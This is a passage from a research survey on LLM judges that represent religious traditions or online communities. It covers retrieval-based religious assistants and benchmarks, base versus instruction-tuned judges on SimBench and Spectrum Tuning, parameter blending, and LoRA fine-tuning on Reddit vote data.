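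Finally, the judge returns a verdict with a citation, such as "Reply B, paragraph 2116". A Catholic reviewer can look up the paragraph in seconds, but the citation doesn't prove that the paragraph determined the verdict. A judge can cite the paragraph correctly and still choose Reply A because it sounds kinder.

### What religious assistants show

*Ansari* (Kadous, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026) describes the assistant of that name, which works in the Sunni tradition and had handled more than 140,000 conversations by March 2026. A general model, currently Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, decides whether to search, reads the results and searches again if necessary, up to ten times per question. The model can search the Qur'an, collections of hadith (reports of the Prophet's words and deeds), an 18,000-page encyclopedia of Islamic law and an encyclopedia of commentary on the Qur'an. Its instructions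 forbid citing a hadith that no search returned or attributing a view to a scholar without a reference.

On IslamicMMLU, a test of 10,013 multiple-choice questions, Ansari scored 94.2 percent, just ahead of Gemini 3 Flash at 93.8. It did better than Gemini on hadith (95.8 to 93.0) but worse on Islamic law (87.2 to 89.1). IslamicLegalBench tested an earlier version of Ansari, which answered 64.5 percent of 718 questions correctly, compared with 67.7 percent for GPT-5 and 65.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ansari did clearly better on questions with a false premise, which it challenged 96.1 percent of the time, compared with 82.4 for GPT-5.

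The evidence that retrieval prevents fabrication is weaker. Kadous and colleagues emphasize that human raters found no hallucinations in 34 answers given during Ramadan, but that result is compatible with a true rate of about 8 percent. On IslamicLegalBench, Ansari's hallucination rate was 21.4 percent, no better than GPT-5's 21.3 or Claude's 19.2. None of these comparisons tests the same model with and without its search tools, so they can't isolate what retrieval added.

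Retrieval also costs money. A typical Ansari conversation uses about 100,000 tokens of context and costs about $0.10. If a verdict cost as much, labeling 50,000 comparisons for a reward model would cost $5,000.

FARSIQA offers a cleaner test because Aghajani Asl and Minaei-Bidgoli compared it with a system that searches once and then answers. FARSIQA searches about 735,000 documents, cut into 1.7 million chunks, from Persian encyclopedias and websites where experts answer religious questions. It breaks a question into as many as four simpler ones, searches for each and discards irrelevant passages. It then checks the remaining passages against a list of the facts needed for the answer, and if any are missing it writes new searches, for up to three rounds. One question was about the birthplace of a certain book's author. The first round identified the author as Sheikh Tusi, and the second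 searched for Sheikh Tusi's birthplace. A Llama 4 model graded whether the answers were correct and supported.

| | Single search | FARSIQA |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 55.3% | 74.3% |
| Answers fully supported by the passages | 80.4% | 81.6% |
| Out-of-scope questions declined | 57.0% | 97.0% |

The more elaborate system gave many more correct answers, but its answers were hardly any more likely to stay within the passages, and almost one in five still went beyond them. For a judge, this suggests that finding the right text and sticking to it are separate problems, and that improving the search mostly solves the first. Three rounds gave a better answer than one round 80 percent of the time and raised the average wait from 15 to 22 seconds, while a fourth round brought no further improvement.

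How faithfully an answer follows the text depends heavily on the model. Khalila, Nasution and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Quranic Studies*, asked 13 open models questions about 20 of the Qur'an's 114 chapters, using passages from a book that describes the chapters. People rated how faithful each answer was to the passages, from 1 to 5. Llama 3.2 averaged 4.62 with 3 billion parameters but 1.38 with 1 billion. The 3-billion-parameter model also scored slightly higher than Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, which averaged 4.57. The averages are all multiples of 1/21, which suggests 21 ratings per model. If so, the two models differ by a single point on one answer. Khalila and colleagues conclude that retrieval improved the answers, but they did not test the models without it.

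These studies mostly measure whether answers are correct and supported by the sources. When two replies are both factually correct, a judge also has to prefer the one that better fits the tradition. In one FaithfulBench conversation, a new employee with a meeting during Friday congregational prayer had decided to pray alone at his desk and wanted help making that work. Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines, correctly explained that the Friday prayer is a distinct communal obligation, but then told him that only he could decide whether to put it off. The reply had few, if any, factual errors, but the benchmark's two judges, which had the relevant Islamic texts in their prompts, scored it −1 and −0.5 on a scale from −1 to +1.

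### Judges with the text in their prompts

*JaleesBench* (2026) introduced this kind of judging for Sunni Islam. Its scenarios come from *Riyad al-Salihin*, a thirteenth-century compilation whose 372 chapters each cover one virtue or vice with relevant verses and hadith. The developers reduced the chapters to 140 scenarios and gave the judge each scenario's proof texts, so it didn't have to rely on its own interpretation of Islamic law.

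The same tests included Ansari, which had the highest score, +0.48, when the user didn't mention a faith. Kadous and colleagues report that adding one page of instructions on holding firm under pressure raised its score to +0.84. A system that already searches the right texts can therefore still need instructions on how to use them. Kadous helped build both Ansari and the benchmark, so an independent replication would be valuable.

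FaithfulBench extends the method to 555 scenarios from eight traditions: Sunni Islam, Roman Catholicism, Eastern Christianity, Protestantism, Judaism, Buddhism, Taoism and, as a control, secular philosophy. A model gives advice, the user pushes back once, and the model replies again. Two judges, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8, score the advice before and after the pushback. For each scenario, the judges have the relevant passages and a note describing faithful advice.

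The experiment tested the adviser under three conditions: with no information about the user's faith, with a one-line label (for example, that the user is a practicing Catholic who wants to live by their faith), and with a one-page guide based on the tradition's sources. The guide is the closest of the three to retrieval, but the adviser doesn't search for anything, and the page is the same for every user from a tradition. The table shows average scores after the pushback.

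| Adviser | No information | Label | Guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.51 | +0.82 | +0.95 |
| Inkling | +0.48 | +0.79 | +0.95 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +0.35 | +0.69 | +0.88 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | +0.09 | +0.54 | +0.91 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.42 | −0.12 | +0.37 |

The label helped every model that Kadous and colleagues tested, whereas labels had almost no average effect on the judges that Occhipinti and colleagues tested. Besides using different models and tasks, the studies compared advice with doctrine in the first case and judges with people's ratings in the second. A model can learn doctrine from books in its training data, but that data contains far less about how a given group would rate an email.

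The guide made the advice more faithful and more resistant to user pressure. When users asked the model to set religion aside, the labeled model gave in and the guided model did not in 424 matched pairs, while the opposite happened in only 54. Under this pressure, the labeled models tended to keep their practical advice but drop the tradition's specific requirement.

This is good evidence that text in the prompt changes what an adviser says, but weaker evidence about judges. The judges had the passages in every condition, so the experiment doesn't show how much the passages improved their verdicts. Their scores correlated at 0.83, but both judges read the same notes and would share any mistake in them. No human raters scored the conversations, though reviewers from the team with knowledge of Islam, Judaism and Catholicism audited a sample of ten scenarios each, including the judges' verdicts.

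Kadous and colleagues also provide some early evidence about training. In a companion experiment, they trained Google's Gemma 4 31B on guided advice that a judge had filtered, and then on preferences between responses. In a version that held half the scenarios out of training, the model's scores on those scenarios rose by 0.90 with no information about the user's faith. That gain is measured on FaithfulBench's own scale, so any errors in the judges' notes would affect it. On a separate benchmark, the share of answers with meaningful religious content rose from 1 to 30 percent, but more religious content is not necessarily more faithful.

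In 2026, Tim Hwang of the Institute for a Christian Machine Intelligence tested how scripture in a prompt affects a model's choices. His benchmark asks a model to choose between a virtuous act that requires sacrifice and an alternative that comes with a rationalization. According to Kadous and colleagues' summary of his results, scripture raised the virtue scores of larger models but not of smaller ones. If a model had room to deliberate, scripture also changed how it played the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer.

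Scripture is unlikely to contain a rule for that game, so it may have shifted the model's general behavior without supplying an answer. A passage's tone could likewise make a judge stricter or gentler. A developer can check for this by replacing the retrieved passages with unrelated ones from the same canon. If the unrelated passages change the verdicts just as much, the judge is not applying the retrieved rule.

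### Wrong passages and ignored ones

Search is less reliable than a system's final answers suggest. Aghajani Asl and Minaei-Bidgoli trained their search model on 24,000 examples from Islamic texts, but its top three results contained on average only 13 percent of the passages a question needed, and its top ten contained 21 percent. Their questions are difficult because many need two particular paragraphs, and the full system makes up for much of the shortfall by searching repeatedly. A judge that searches only once can't make up for a poor result this way, and it may give a confident verdict based on an irrelevant passage.

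Search software ranks passages by how close they are to the case, so it returns something even when nothing in the canon applies. FARSIQA avoids some of these irrelevant results by screening questions before it searches, which largely explains why it declined so many more of the out-of-scope questions. Those questions, such as one about the meaning of the Japanese flag, were easy to recognize. A judge would face harder cases, such as whether an email is polite by Catholic standards. It needs to be able to report that no passage applies, or it will cite an irrelevant one to support its own opinion.

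A judge can also find the right passage and override it. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Trustworthy Alignment of Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the true answer in a passage with a false one of the same type, then asking models to choose between the two. Two versions of Llama 2 gave the two answers almost equal probabilities. A third model, Vicuna, favored the passage's answer but still gave the memorized one a probability of about 0.25.

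These were small models from 2023 answering factual questions, and current judges may follow passages better. But passages about values could be harder to follow, because developers train assistants to favor some values over others. The FaithfulBench results hint at this, since even with the guide, the two best advisers averaged +0.90 in Sunni Islam, compared with +1.00 in Buddhism. Kadous and colleagues suggest that the Islamic scenarios more often require the adviser to say that something is forbidden, which training for helpfulness discourages. They also acknowledge that the notes for those scenarios may be stricter.

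Zhang and colleagues propose training the model to answer from the retrieved passage, rather than from what it remembers from training. The training rewards responses that contain the passage's answer and penalizes those that contain the remembered answer or neither answer. A judge trained this way would follow a badly chosen passage just as readily as a good one, so the method makes sense only when the search finds suitable passages.

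### Schools, ranks and customs

An assistant can handle a disagreement within a tradition by describing both sides. Ansari has instructions not to declare one legitimate position correct, and FARSIQA has instructions to stay neutral. A judge comparing two replies usually has to pick one. If each reply follows a different school of Islamic law, the verdict favors a school whether or not the developer intended it. Neutral instructions don't remove the problem, since IslamicMMLU measured bias and found that Ansari leaned toward the Shafi'i school.

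Protestant churches share a Bible but not a standard for interpreting it. Kadous and colleagues first used a single guide for six Protestant denominational families. Average scores ranged from +0.79 on Lutheran scenarios to +0.32 on Methodist ones, so the benchmark was partly measuring which denomination the guide resembled. They then wrote 50 ordinary pastoral questions and had a model answer each one seven times, using a different Protestant tradition's authoritative texts each time. The concrete advice was the same for 78 percent of the questions, differed in emphasis for 6 percent and differed in substance for 16 percent. The substantive disagreements were mainly about the use of force, oaths, bodily and calendar rules, money and households. One family of models wrote and compared all the answers, so the true amount of disagreement could be higher or lower.

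The final benchmark scores only questions on which the traditions agree. A judge in use must also handle questions on which they disagree, because users will ask about subjects such as oaths and money. The developer can assign a school or denomination instead of a whole religion and search only its texts. Where those texts still conflict, the judge can record a tie, which a reward model treats as a score gap of zero.

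Passages also differ in authority. Chao (2026), in *When AI Is Your Pastor*, tested models on 120 Christian scenarios with scoring rules that vary by tradition. In a Catholic scenario, a reply loses points for treating apostolic succession (the unbroken line of bishops from the apostles) as a matter of private opinion. Yet the framework classifies ordination and church government as secondary doctrine, as many Protestants would. Catholic theology also ranks its own teachings, from dogma down to common theological opinion. Passages of dogma and opinion look alike in a prompt unless the index records their rank. Chao found that asking models to compare perspectives helped with disputed doctrines but could do harm with core doctrines and urgent pastoral cases. That experiment tested instructions, not retrieval, but it suggests that a judge needs to take the type of question into account.

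A text may also state a rule without showing how believers apply it. In one FaithfulBench scenario, a Catholic must decide about assisted dying on behalf of a terminally ill father. The Catechism prohibits it, but under the judges' notes a reply scores at most 0 if it only reports the prohibition and refers the user to a priest, because good counsel should also support the user and point to palliative care. A judge given only the prohibition might give that reply full marks.

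Much of FaithfulBench's success may therefore depend on interpretation done in advance. This is practical when the set of prompts is fixed, since the 555 notes served more than 200,000 judgments. For new prompts, the collection itself has to contain interpretation. Ansari can search commentary but did so in only 3.2 percent of a sample of conversations, compared with 51.6 percent for the Qur'an and 34.1 percent for the encyclopedia of law. FARSIQA's collection includes about 304,000 expert answers to believers' questions, with the original question attached to each chunk of an answer. These answers show rules applied to actual situations, which may be more useful to a judge than the rules alone.

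### Doctrine and what adherents think

Even perfect retrieval of a tradition's texts can give a judge the wrong values if the developer wants it to reproduce members' judgments. Suppose a church's teaching rules out Reply A, but 70 percent of its members prefer it to Reply B. A judge that follows the doctrine always picks Reply B, so on this case its mode match with the members is zero and its distribution match is 0.30. A judge that picks Reply A 70 percent of the time matches the members' distribution exactly but contradicts the doctrine in those cases.

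Members can depart from doctrine without openly disagreeing with it, since some have never read the texts and others follow local custom. Their ratings can also differ from doctrine because a rating records how someone reacted to a reply, while the texts set out what believers ought to do. A devout Catholic who would never visit a medium might still rate Reply A highly because it treats a grieving woman gently.

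Kadous and colleagues explicitly choose doctrine, as the tradition's own texts state it, over the user's approximation of it. That standard suits an assistant for people who have asked to live by their faith, but not a judge that has to predict which comments members of a religious forum would find offensive.

Retrieval can also represent what a tradition's members think if the collection contains their views. ValuesRAG (2025) uses a model to summarize individual people's values from their answers to the World Values Survey, then retrieves the summaries of people who are demographically similar to the person it has to represent. This replaces scripture with evidence about what people think, but it depends on demographics being a good guide to values, and they are a poor guide to what people consider toxic.

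A developer who hasn't decided whether the judge should represent a tradition's texts or its members' views can estimate how much the choice matters. They can take a few dozen cases on which the texts are clear, ask members for their own verdicts, and count how often those verdicts disagree with the texts.

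## Using base models as judges

Most judges are instruction-tuned, but a developer can instead use the base model, the version from before that training. A base model might represent assigned values better because it has learned to continue text by people with widely differing views and has not yet been trained to answer as one particular character.

Researchers have tested this mainly by predicting people's ratings and survey answers, not by training another model on a base model's verdicts.

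### How assistant training can narrow a model's opinions

Suppose 60 percent of a community's posts favor reply A and 40 percent favor reply B. A base model trained on those posts incurs a penalty of −log p for each one, where p is the probability it gave to the opinion in the post. If it gives A a probability of 0.60, its average penalty is 0.67. If it gives A a probability of 0.95, the average rises to 1.23, because the penalty for each post favoring B rises to 3.0. Giving B no probability would make the penalty infinite. This objective is called mass-covering because the model has to keep some probability on every opinion people express.

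Assistant training often includes reinforcement learning, which makes answers more common if a reward model scores them highly. A penalty discourages the model from departing from the base model, but it averages over the answers the model gives, not the answers people give. If the base model reflects a community in which 60 percent choose A and 40 percent choose B, a model that always chooses A incurs a penalty of only 0.51, which a modest reward for A can outweigh. This objective is mode-seeking, meaning the model can settle on the best-rewarded answer and rarely give the others.

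The model may still choose B sometimes. If the reward for A exceeds the reward for B by twice the penalty's weight, the best balance is to choose A about 92 percent of the time. A reward model trained on those verdicts would greatly exaggerate the community's preference for A.

*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) uses the contrast between these objectives to explain why assistants predict opinion poorly on questions that divide people.

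### Reading a verdict from token probabilities

A base model continues a document, so the developer has to write a document in which the next word is the verdict. Occhipinti and colleagues wrote prompts that contained a question, the text to be rated and five lettered options. Each prompt ended with "Answer: (", so the natural continuation was a letter from A to E.

The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so one run gives the whole spread of answers. The developer reads the probabilities of the option letters and divides each by their total. If A has 0.54, B has 0.36 and all other tokens share the remaining 0.10, the verdict is 60 percent A and 40 percent B.

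The share of probability that a base model puts on valid answers shows whether it is answering the question at all. In the tests by Occhipinti and colleagues, every base model put at least 96.7 percent of its probability on the option letters. In *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025), which used other questions and a different prompt layout, the base models put only about half of their probability on valid answers. A developer should check this share before trusting the verdicts.

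With an instruction-tuned model, the developer can either read token probabilities or ask for percentages directly, such as "Option A: 60%, Option B: 40%". Hu and colleagues tried both methods on several instruction-tuned models, and the stated percentages matched people much better every time. A study that uses only token probabilities to compare base and instruction-tuned models may therefore underestimate the instruction-tuned ones.

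### Eleven judges with and without assistant training

Occhipinti and colleagues tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of 11 models, using token probabilities to read the answers of both. Naming a demographic group in the prompt moved 10 of the 11 base models closer to that group's ratings. On average, distribution match rose by 0.014 and mode match by 0.032. The gain in mode match matters because base models spread their answers widely, at 92 percent of the maximum possible spread compared with 27 percent for the instruction-tuned versions. Spreading answers does not in itself improve mode match, so naming the group must have changed which answer the base models favored.

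On average, the label brought the base models closer to every group, but it moved the instruction-tuned versions further from several minority groups. Base models were also less sensitive to wording. Rewriting the prompt as an interview changed the label's effect by no more than 0.007 for any group.

But without labels, the instruction-tuned versions already scored 0.077 higher than the base models in distribution match. That lead is more than five times the average gain from labeling a base model, so a base model with a label was still usually a worse judge than its instruction-tuned version without one. Occhipinti and colleagues explain this by separating errors in reading the text, which make a judge wrong about every group, from errors about how one group differs from the rest. Instruction-tuning reduced only the errors in reading the text.

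The base models may also have known little about the groups. On offensiveness, the label for Black raters raised the base models' ratings by only 0.005, about a tenth of the real difference between those raters and raters as a whole. The labels for White raters, Asian raters, men and women all lowered the ratings. Because the base models had already rated the comments too harshly, almost any label that lowered their ratings would have improved the match.

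Subtracting one label's effect from another's removes this general shift. The table gives the result for the Black and White labels. For a faithful judge, it would match the real difference between the two groups' average ratings.

| Task | Real difference | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | +0.070 | +0.075 | +0.106 |
| Politeness | +0.029 | −0.032 | −0.048 |
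| Intimacy | +0.043 | +0.019 | +0.047 |

The base models were almost exactly right about how the groups differ on offensiveness, while the instruction-tuned models exaggerated the difference. The instruction-tuned models were closer on intimacy, and both types got the direction of the difference wrong on politeness. The base models therefore avoided the worst exaggeration in this study, but they weren't consistently more accurate.

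### SimBench and questions that divide people

SimBench tests how well models predict the spread of a population's answers. It combines 20 datasets of survey answers, moral dilemmas, economic choices and other judgments, and Hu and colleagues ran 45 models on it. They measure error by total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for the prediction to match the real spread. The score compares that distance with the distance for an even guess across all options:

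S = 100 × (1 − distance of prediction / distance of even guess)

If people split 70–30 on a question, a 50–50 guess is off by 0.20. A prediction of 60–40 is off by 0.10 and scores 50, while a prediction of 90–10 is off by 0.20 and scores 0. Because the formula fails when people split 50–50, Hu and colleagues divide by the average distance for the whole dataset.

The best instruction-tuned model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80. The best base model, OLMo 2 with 32 billion parameters, scored 15.90. These models differ in much more than assistant training, so pairs from one family, such as the Alibaba Qwen2.5 models in the table, are more informative.

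| Parameters | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8.84 | −12.04 |
| 7 billion | 8.75 | 6.36 |
| 14 billion | 11.92 | 20.75 |
| 32 billion | 12.27 | 23.76 |
| 72 billion | 13.34 | 27.61 |

The base version did better than the instruction-tuned version at the two smaller sizes and clearly worse from 14 billion parameters upward. Hu and colleagues took the base models' answers from token probabilities and asked the instruction-tuned models to state percentages. The comparison therefore shows how each type does with the method that suits it but can't isolate the effect of training. When they used token probabilities for instruction-tuned models, many scored far below zero.

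That result seems to conflict with the 0.077 lead that Occhipinti and colleagues found using token probabilities. This may be partly because their measure gives partial credit for a rating one step away from the right one. Total variation distance gives none, so it penalizes a judge much more for putting nearly all its probability on an answer that narrowly misses.

Hu and colleagues also sorted the questions by how much people disagreed, measured by normalized entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when people divide evenly among all the options. Across 13 pairs of models, instruction-tuning added as much as 40 points on questions with near-consensus. The benefit fell steadily as disagreement rose (r = −0.942) and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, which is a split of roughly 76–24 on a question with two options. Base models did better on questions that divided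 people more evenly than that. The correlation is between averages for groups of questions, and individual questions vary far more.

Hu and colleagues then estimated how much of the effect of instruction-tuning came from narrower answers. Instruction-tuning lowered the normalized entropy of a model's predictions by 0.11, and this narrowing lowered performance by 1.74 points. All the other effects added 6.46 points, for a net gain of 4.72. They attribute the 6.46 points to better instruction-following, but the figure also includes whatever the models gained from stating percentages.

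The scores from OLMo 2 complicate the mode-seeking explanation. The 13-billion-parameter base model scored 13.83. Its score fell to −20.54 after training on example answers, then recovered to 9.42 after further training on preferences. Training on example answers uses the same kind of objective as the original training, so mode-seeking reinforcement learning can't have caused the fall. Perhaps the intermediate model was bad at stating percentages, or perhaps a narrow set of example answers is enough to narrow a model's opinions.

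### Religious and political groups on SimBench

A separate part of SimBench asks models to predict the answers of specific groups. Hu and colleagues compared each model's score for a group with its score for the general population on the same question. Scores fell most for groups defined by how religious they were or how often they practiced their religion (−9.91). They fell about half as much for groups defined by political views (−4.97) or religious affiliation (−4.83), and slightly for groups defined by gender (−1.24).

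This is a problem for a developer who wants to assign a judge religious values. But the researchers chose questions on which groups differed most, so the losses on ordinary questions should be smaller. All five models were instruction-tuned, so the comparison doesn't show whether a base model would lose less.

Most of SimBench also asks about people's own opinions and choices, which is quite different from judging text. One of the closer tasks, predicting how funny people find jokes, was among the hardest. Even the best models did very poorly on it, often worse than if they had assumed that people's answers were spread evenly across the options. Giving models more time to reason did not meaningfully improve scores overall. The strongest models tested date from early 2025, so the scores probably understate what current models can do.

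### Training a base model on human choices

A developer can try to keep the base model's spread of opinion while teaching it to answer questions about people. In *Centaur*, Binz and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a large collection of people's choices in psychology experiments. They computed the training loss only on those choices, not on the surrounding text.

Training on human choices improved two base models' scores on SimBench, but only the smaller of the resulting models, Minitaur, also beat the ordinary instruction-tuned version. Minitaur scored 14.50, compared with 4.12 for its 8-billion-parameter base model and −0.15 for the instruction-tuned version. The larger model, Centaur, scored 8.54, compared with 1.21 for its base model and 16.56 for the instruction-tuned version.

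*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a critique of claims made for Centaur, argues that anyone evaluating a fine-tuned model needs to examine its training data closely. A model can do well on new participants in familiar kinds of experiment without having learned anything general about people. SimBench is a tougher test in this respect because its tasks are more varied than the laboratory experiments in Psych-101.

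Spectrum Tuning uses a wider mix of data, with more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources. Many of the tasks consist of one person's answers or ratings. Sorensen and colleagues write a short description of each task, add the questions and answers in random order, and train a base model to predict only the answers. For the first answer, the model has only the description, so it does best by spreading its probability over the plausible answers in realistic proportions. It can then use each answer as evidence about the person when predicting the next one. The researchers omit the description in one case out of five, so that the model has to learn from the answers alone. They train on the data only once, which helps to keep the probabilities realistic.

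The method was applied to models with 8 to 14 billion parameters from three families, which were then tested on data from new sources. In 21 comparisons of distribution match, the resulting models beat their base models in 10, tied in 10 and did worse in 1. They also put more than 90 percent of their probability on valid answers, so the method largely fixes the base models' tendency not to answer the question.

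The same study offers some of the best evidence that ordinary assistant training makes models worse at learning from examples. Sorensen and colleagues gave base and instruction-tuned models a description and several examples from tasks such as predicting one person's opinions. The instruction-tuned version was significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and significantly more accurate in 7. But on ordinary tests of knowledge and ability, it was more accurate in 8 of 24 comparisons and less accurate in 2. A developer who plans to show a judge members' past judgments therefore has a reason to try the base version too. Spectrum Tuning mostly preserved the base model's ability to learn from examples but didn't improve it much.

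The narrowing also seems to be reversible. When Sorensen and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models instead of base models, the resulting models matched distributions equally well, although they were slightly worse at learning from examples. However, the new models generally did worse than ordinary assistants on standard tests, and they often ignored precise instructions such as "In five words". Ignoring instructions could be a problem for a judge that has to apply detailed rules.

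### Blending the two versions

The cheapest way to combine a base model with its instruction-tuned version is to average their parameters. The simplest formula, as written in *EpiCaR* (2026), is

θ_merged = (1 − λ) θ_base + λ θ_tuned

where θ stands for all of a model's parameters and λ is the share taken from the instruction-tuned version. With λ at 0.5, a parameter that is 0.2 in one model and 0.4 in the other becomes 0.3. The calculation needs no training data and no specialized chips.

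Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, mainly used a variant that interpolates along a curve, but found similar results with straight averages. They studied calibration, meaning whether a model that gives an answer a 70 percent probability is right about 70 percent of the time. On a set of difficult exam questions, the average calibration error of Google's Gemma 3 12B was 0.02 before instruction-tuning and 0.53 afterwards. An equal blend of the two versions had an error of 0.27. The blend also answered 44.1 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 42.4 percent for the base model and 39.8 percent for the instruction-tuned one.

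Exam questions have right answers, so results on them are only indirect evidence about values. On SimBench, the best blend scored 20.4, compared with 7.7 for the base model and 18.2 for the instruction-tuned one. The 2.2-point gain over the instruction-tuned model is small, and it may be overstated because it comes from the best of several blends. A developer would need some of the group's own judgments to choose λ and others to check the choice.

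Blending also undoes some of what assistant training teaches. An equal blend of the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B followed 48 percent of instructions correctly, down from 77 percent for the instruction-tuned version. Safety fell with much less blending. On ToxiGen, a test of toxic language, the instruction-tuned version scored 86.4 for safety and the base version 43.2, while a blend with only 10 percent of the base version scored 58.2. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier argue that a blend is at least as safe as the base model, which anyone can already download, but most of their blends of a Qwen model scored slightly below its base version. This may matter less for a judge that outputs only a letter than for a chatbot, but the judge's ratings of toxic text would still need checking.

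Both blending and Spectrum Tuning require access to a model's parameters. The companies behind the leading commercial models generally don't release their parameters or offer the base versions, so a developer who chooses a base model usually gives up some general ability as well as assistant training.

### Judging whole responses

Most of these tests involve a short text or a survey question with fixed options, but a judge used in training often has to compare two long replies or apply several written criteria to a single reply.

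*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of predicting how people judge whole texts, such as short stories and news articles. One kind of model used only scores on written criteria and checks by computer programs, while the other also learned directly from the texts and people's preferences. The second kind predicted preferences better in all seven fields studied, and the criteria captured least when the preferences came from community votes. Written criteria may therefore leave out part of what a community values, even if the judge applies them well, and training on members' preferences can capture some of it.

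Base models have mixed results when choosing between replies. *Spectrum Tuning* tested how well models could predict a person's preferences among chatbot replies from up to three of that person's earlier preferences. The instruction-tuned version was more accurate than the base model for Gemma (44.6 percent compared with 38.0) and Llama (39.5 and 36.0), but less accurate for Qwen (46.3 and 52.0). Sorensen and colleagues point out that predicting chatbot preferences is close to what assistant training optimizes, which may be why base models lose some of their usual advantage. A developer with an open model can test both versions on the same sample of members' choices before picking one.

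## Fine-tuning a judge on a community's votes and ratings

A prompt can hold hundreds of judgments from a community's members, but the judge has to process them again for every verdict. Fine-tuning trains the judge's parameters on the judgments once, and it can use tens of thousands of them. Online communities already produce that many because members constantly vote on each other's comments.

These studies tested how well tuned judges predict a community's votes or ratings that researchers collected. None used a tuned judge's verdicts to train another model.

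### From votes to verdicts

The developer first gathers the community's votes and ratings. Votes are plentiful, but a forum usually publishes only the total, which doesn't show who voted or how the votes split. Ratings include a record of who gave them, though they cost money to collect.

The developer then turns the votes into labels by setting a score cutoff. The cutoff should depend on the forum, because 50 points may be a high score for a comment in a small forum but an ordinary one in a large forum. Ratings can serve as labels directly.

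Before training, the developer sets aside whole threads as test data, because comments in one thread share a topic and an audience. If a judge trains on half of a thread about an unpopular game update, it can learn that complaints about the update won votes, and it will score higher on the other half than it would on a new thread. All ratings of the same text should also go on the same side of the split between training and test data.

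After training, the judge can return a label or an expected rating. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* shows how the second option works. Its judge, Qwen 3.6 27B, rates critiques of arguments in fields such as philosophy and AI safety strategy. These ratings concern the quality of reasoning rather than values, but they too lack a checkable answer. The judge writes a single digit from 0 to 9, and its score is

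expected rating = Σ k × p(k)

where p(k) is the probability it gives to the digit k. A judge that puts 0.2 on 6, 0.5 on 7 and 0.3 on 8 gives an expected rating of 7.1.

The training target is a bell curve centered on the expert's rating. For a rating of 7, the curve might put 40 percent of the probability on 7, 24 percent each on 6 and 8, and 5 percent each on 5 and 9, so training penalizes small errors less than large ones. Training on the expected rating alone wouldn't prevent a judge from reaching 4.5 by putting half its probability on 0 and half on 9.

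Training the judge for twelve passes on only 262 rated critiques roughly halved its error in ranking held-out critiques on one split, from 0.111 to 0.053. The untrained judge gave 29 percent of the worst model-written critiques a score of at least 0.9 out of 1, while the trained judge gave none of them a score that high. The improvement in ranking persisted when the critiques were reworded, so the judge had learned more than the wording of its training examples.

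### How LoRA works

Updating every parameter of a large model takes a lot of memory, and storing a full copy for each community takes a lot of space. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, avoids both problems by freezing the original parameters and training a small set of added ones.

Most of a language model's parameters sit in large tables of numbers called weight matrices. LoRA replaces a matrix W with

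W + (α / r) × B × A

where B is tall and narrow, A is short and wide, and r is the number of columns in B and of rows in A. Training changes only A and B. The constant α controls the size of the adjustment.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With r set to 8, A and B together contain 65,536, or 0.4 percent as many. Their product can change W in only eight independent directions, but that is often enough to change how a model uses what it has already learned.

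The trained matrices form an adapter, which a developer can store separately from the model. One copy of the model can then serve 15 communities with 15 adapters, and switching communities is almost as easy as switching prompts.

### Fifteen Reddit communities

*VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan et al., 2026) compared tuned and prompted models on 75,000 comments from 15 Reddit communities. The communities cover gaming, science, Q&A, advice and politics, and include r/AskHistorians, r/legaladvice and r/socialism.

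A comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes. Goyal and colleagues labeled a comment "high" if its score was above the 95th percentile for its community and "low" if it was below the 70th. (An appendix describes the low group as the bottom 30 percent, which would probably make the test easier.) They dropped the comments in between to get cleaner labels, then sampled up to 2,500 high and 2,500 low comments from each community. They trained the judges on 80 percent of these comments and tested them on the rest. They stratified the split by community rather than by thread, so the judges may have trained on comments from the same threads as some test comments.

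The main measure was AUROC, the chance that a judge ranks a random high-scoring comment above a random low-scoring one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The table compares one model trained on all the communities with a separate model for each. BERT and ModernBERT are text encoders, which turn text into numbers for a classifier instead of writing a reply. The other two methods are simpler statistical models that use measured features of the text, such as politeness and pronoun use.

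| Method | One pooled model | Separate models |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| XGBoost | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| BERT | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| ModernBERT | 0.73 | 0.74 |

Goyal and colleagues also used LoRA to tune two language models with 4 billion parameters each, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, which scored between 0.64 and 0.71. Prompted models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, scored at most 0.62. Step-by-step reasoning did not help them, and three examples from the community helped little or not at all.

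Always choosing the less toxic comment scored 0.45, slightly worse than guessing, so a developer can't substitute an ordinary toxicity filter for a community's values.

Even the best encoder, with an AUROC of 0.74, would rank a low-scoring comment above a high-scoring one 26 percent of the time. If a developer trained a reward model on those verdicts, about a quarter of the preferences would be wrong. Ordinary pairs would be even harder to rank, because the test left out comments with middling scores. When Goyal and colleagues counted the top 10 percent as high instead of the top 5, ModernBERT's AUROC fell to 0.70. With only the top 1 percent, it rose to 0.79.

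### How much of the lead comes from the scoring

ModernBERT's lead of 0.12 over the best prompted model may be less decisive than it looks, because the encoders gave probabilities while the prompted models answered only HIGH or LOW.

Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, shows why this matters. Standard software counts a tie between two comments as half a success, so for hard labels

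AUROC = (true-positive rate + true-negative rate) / 2

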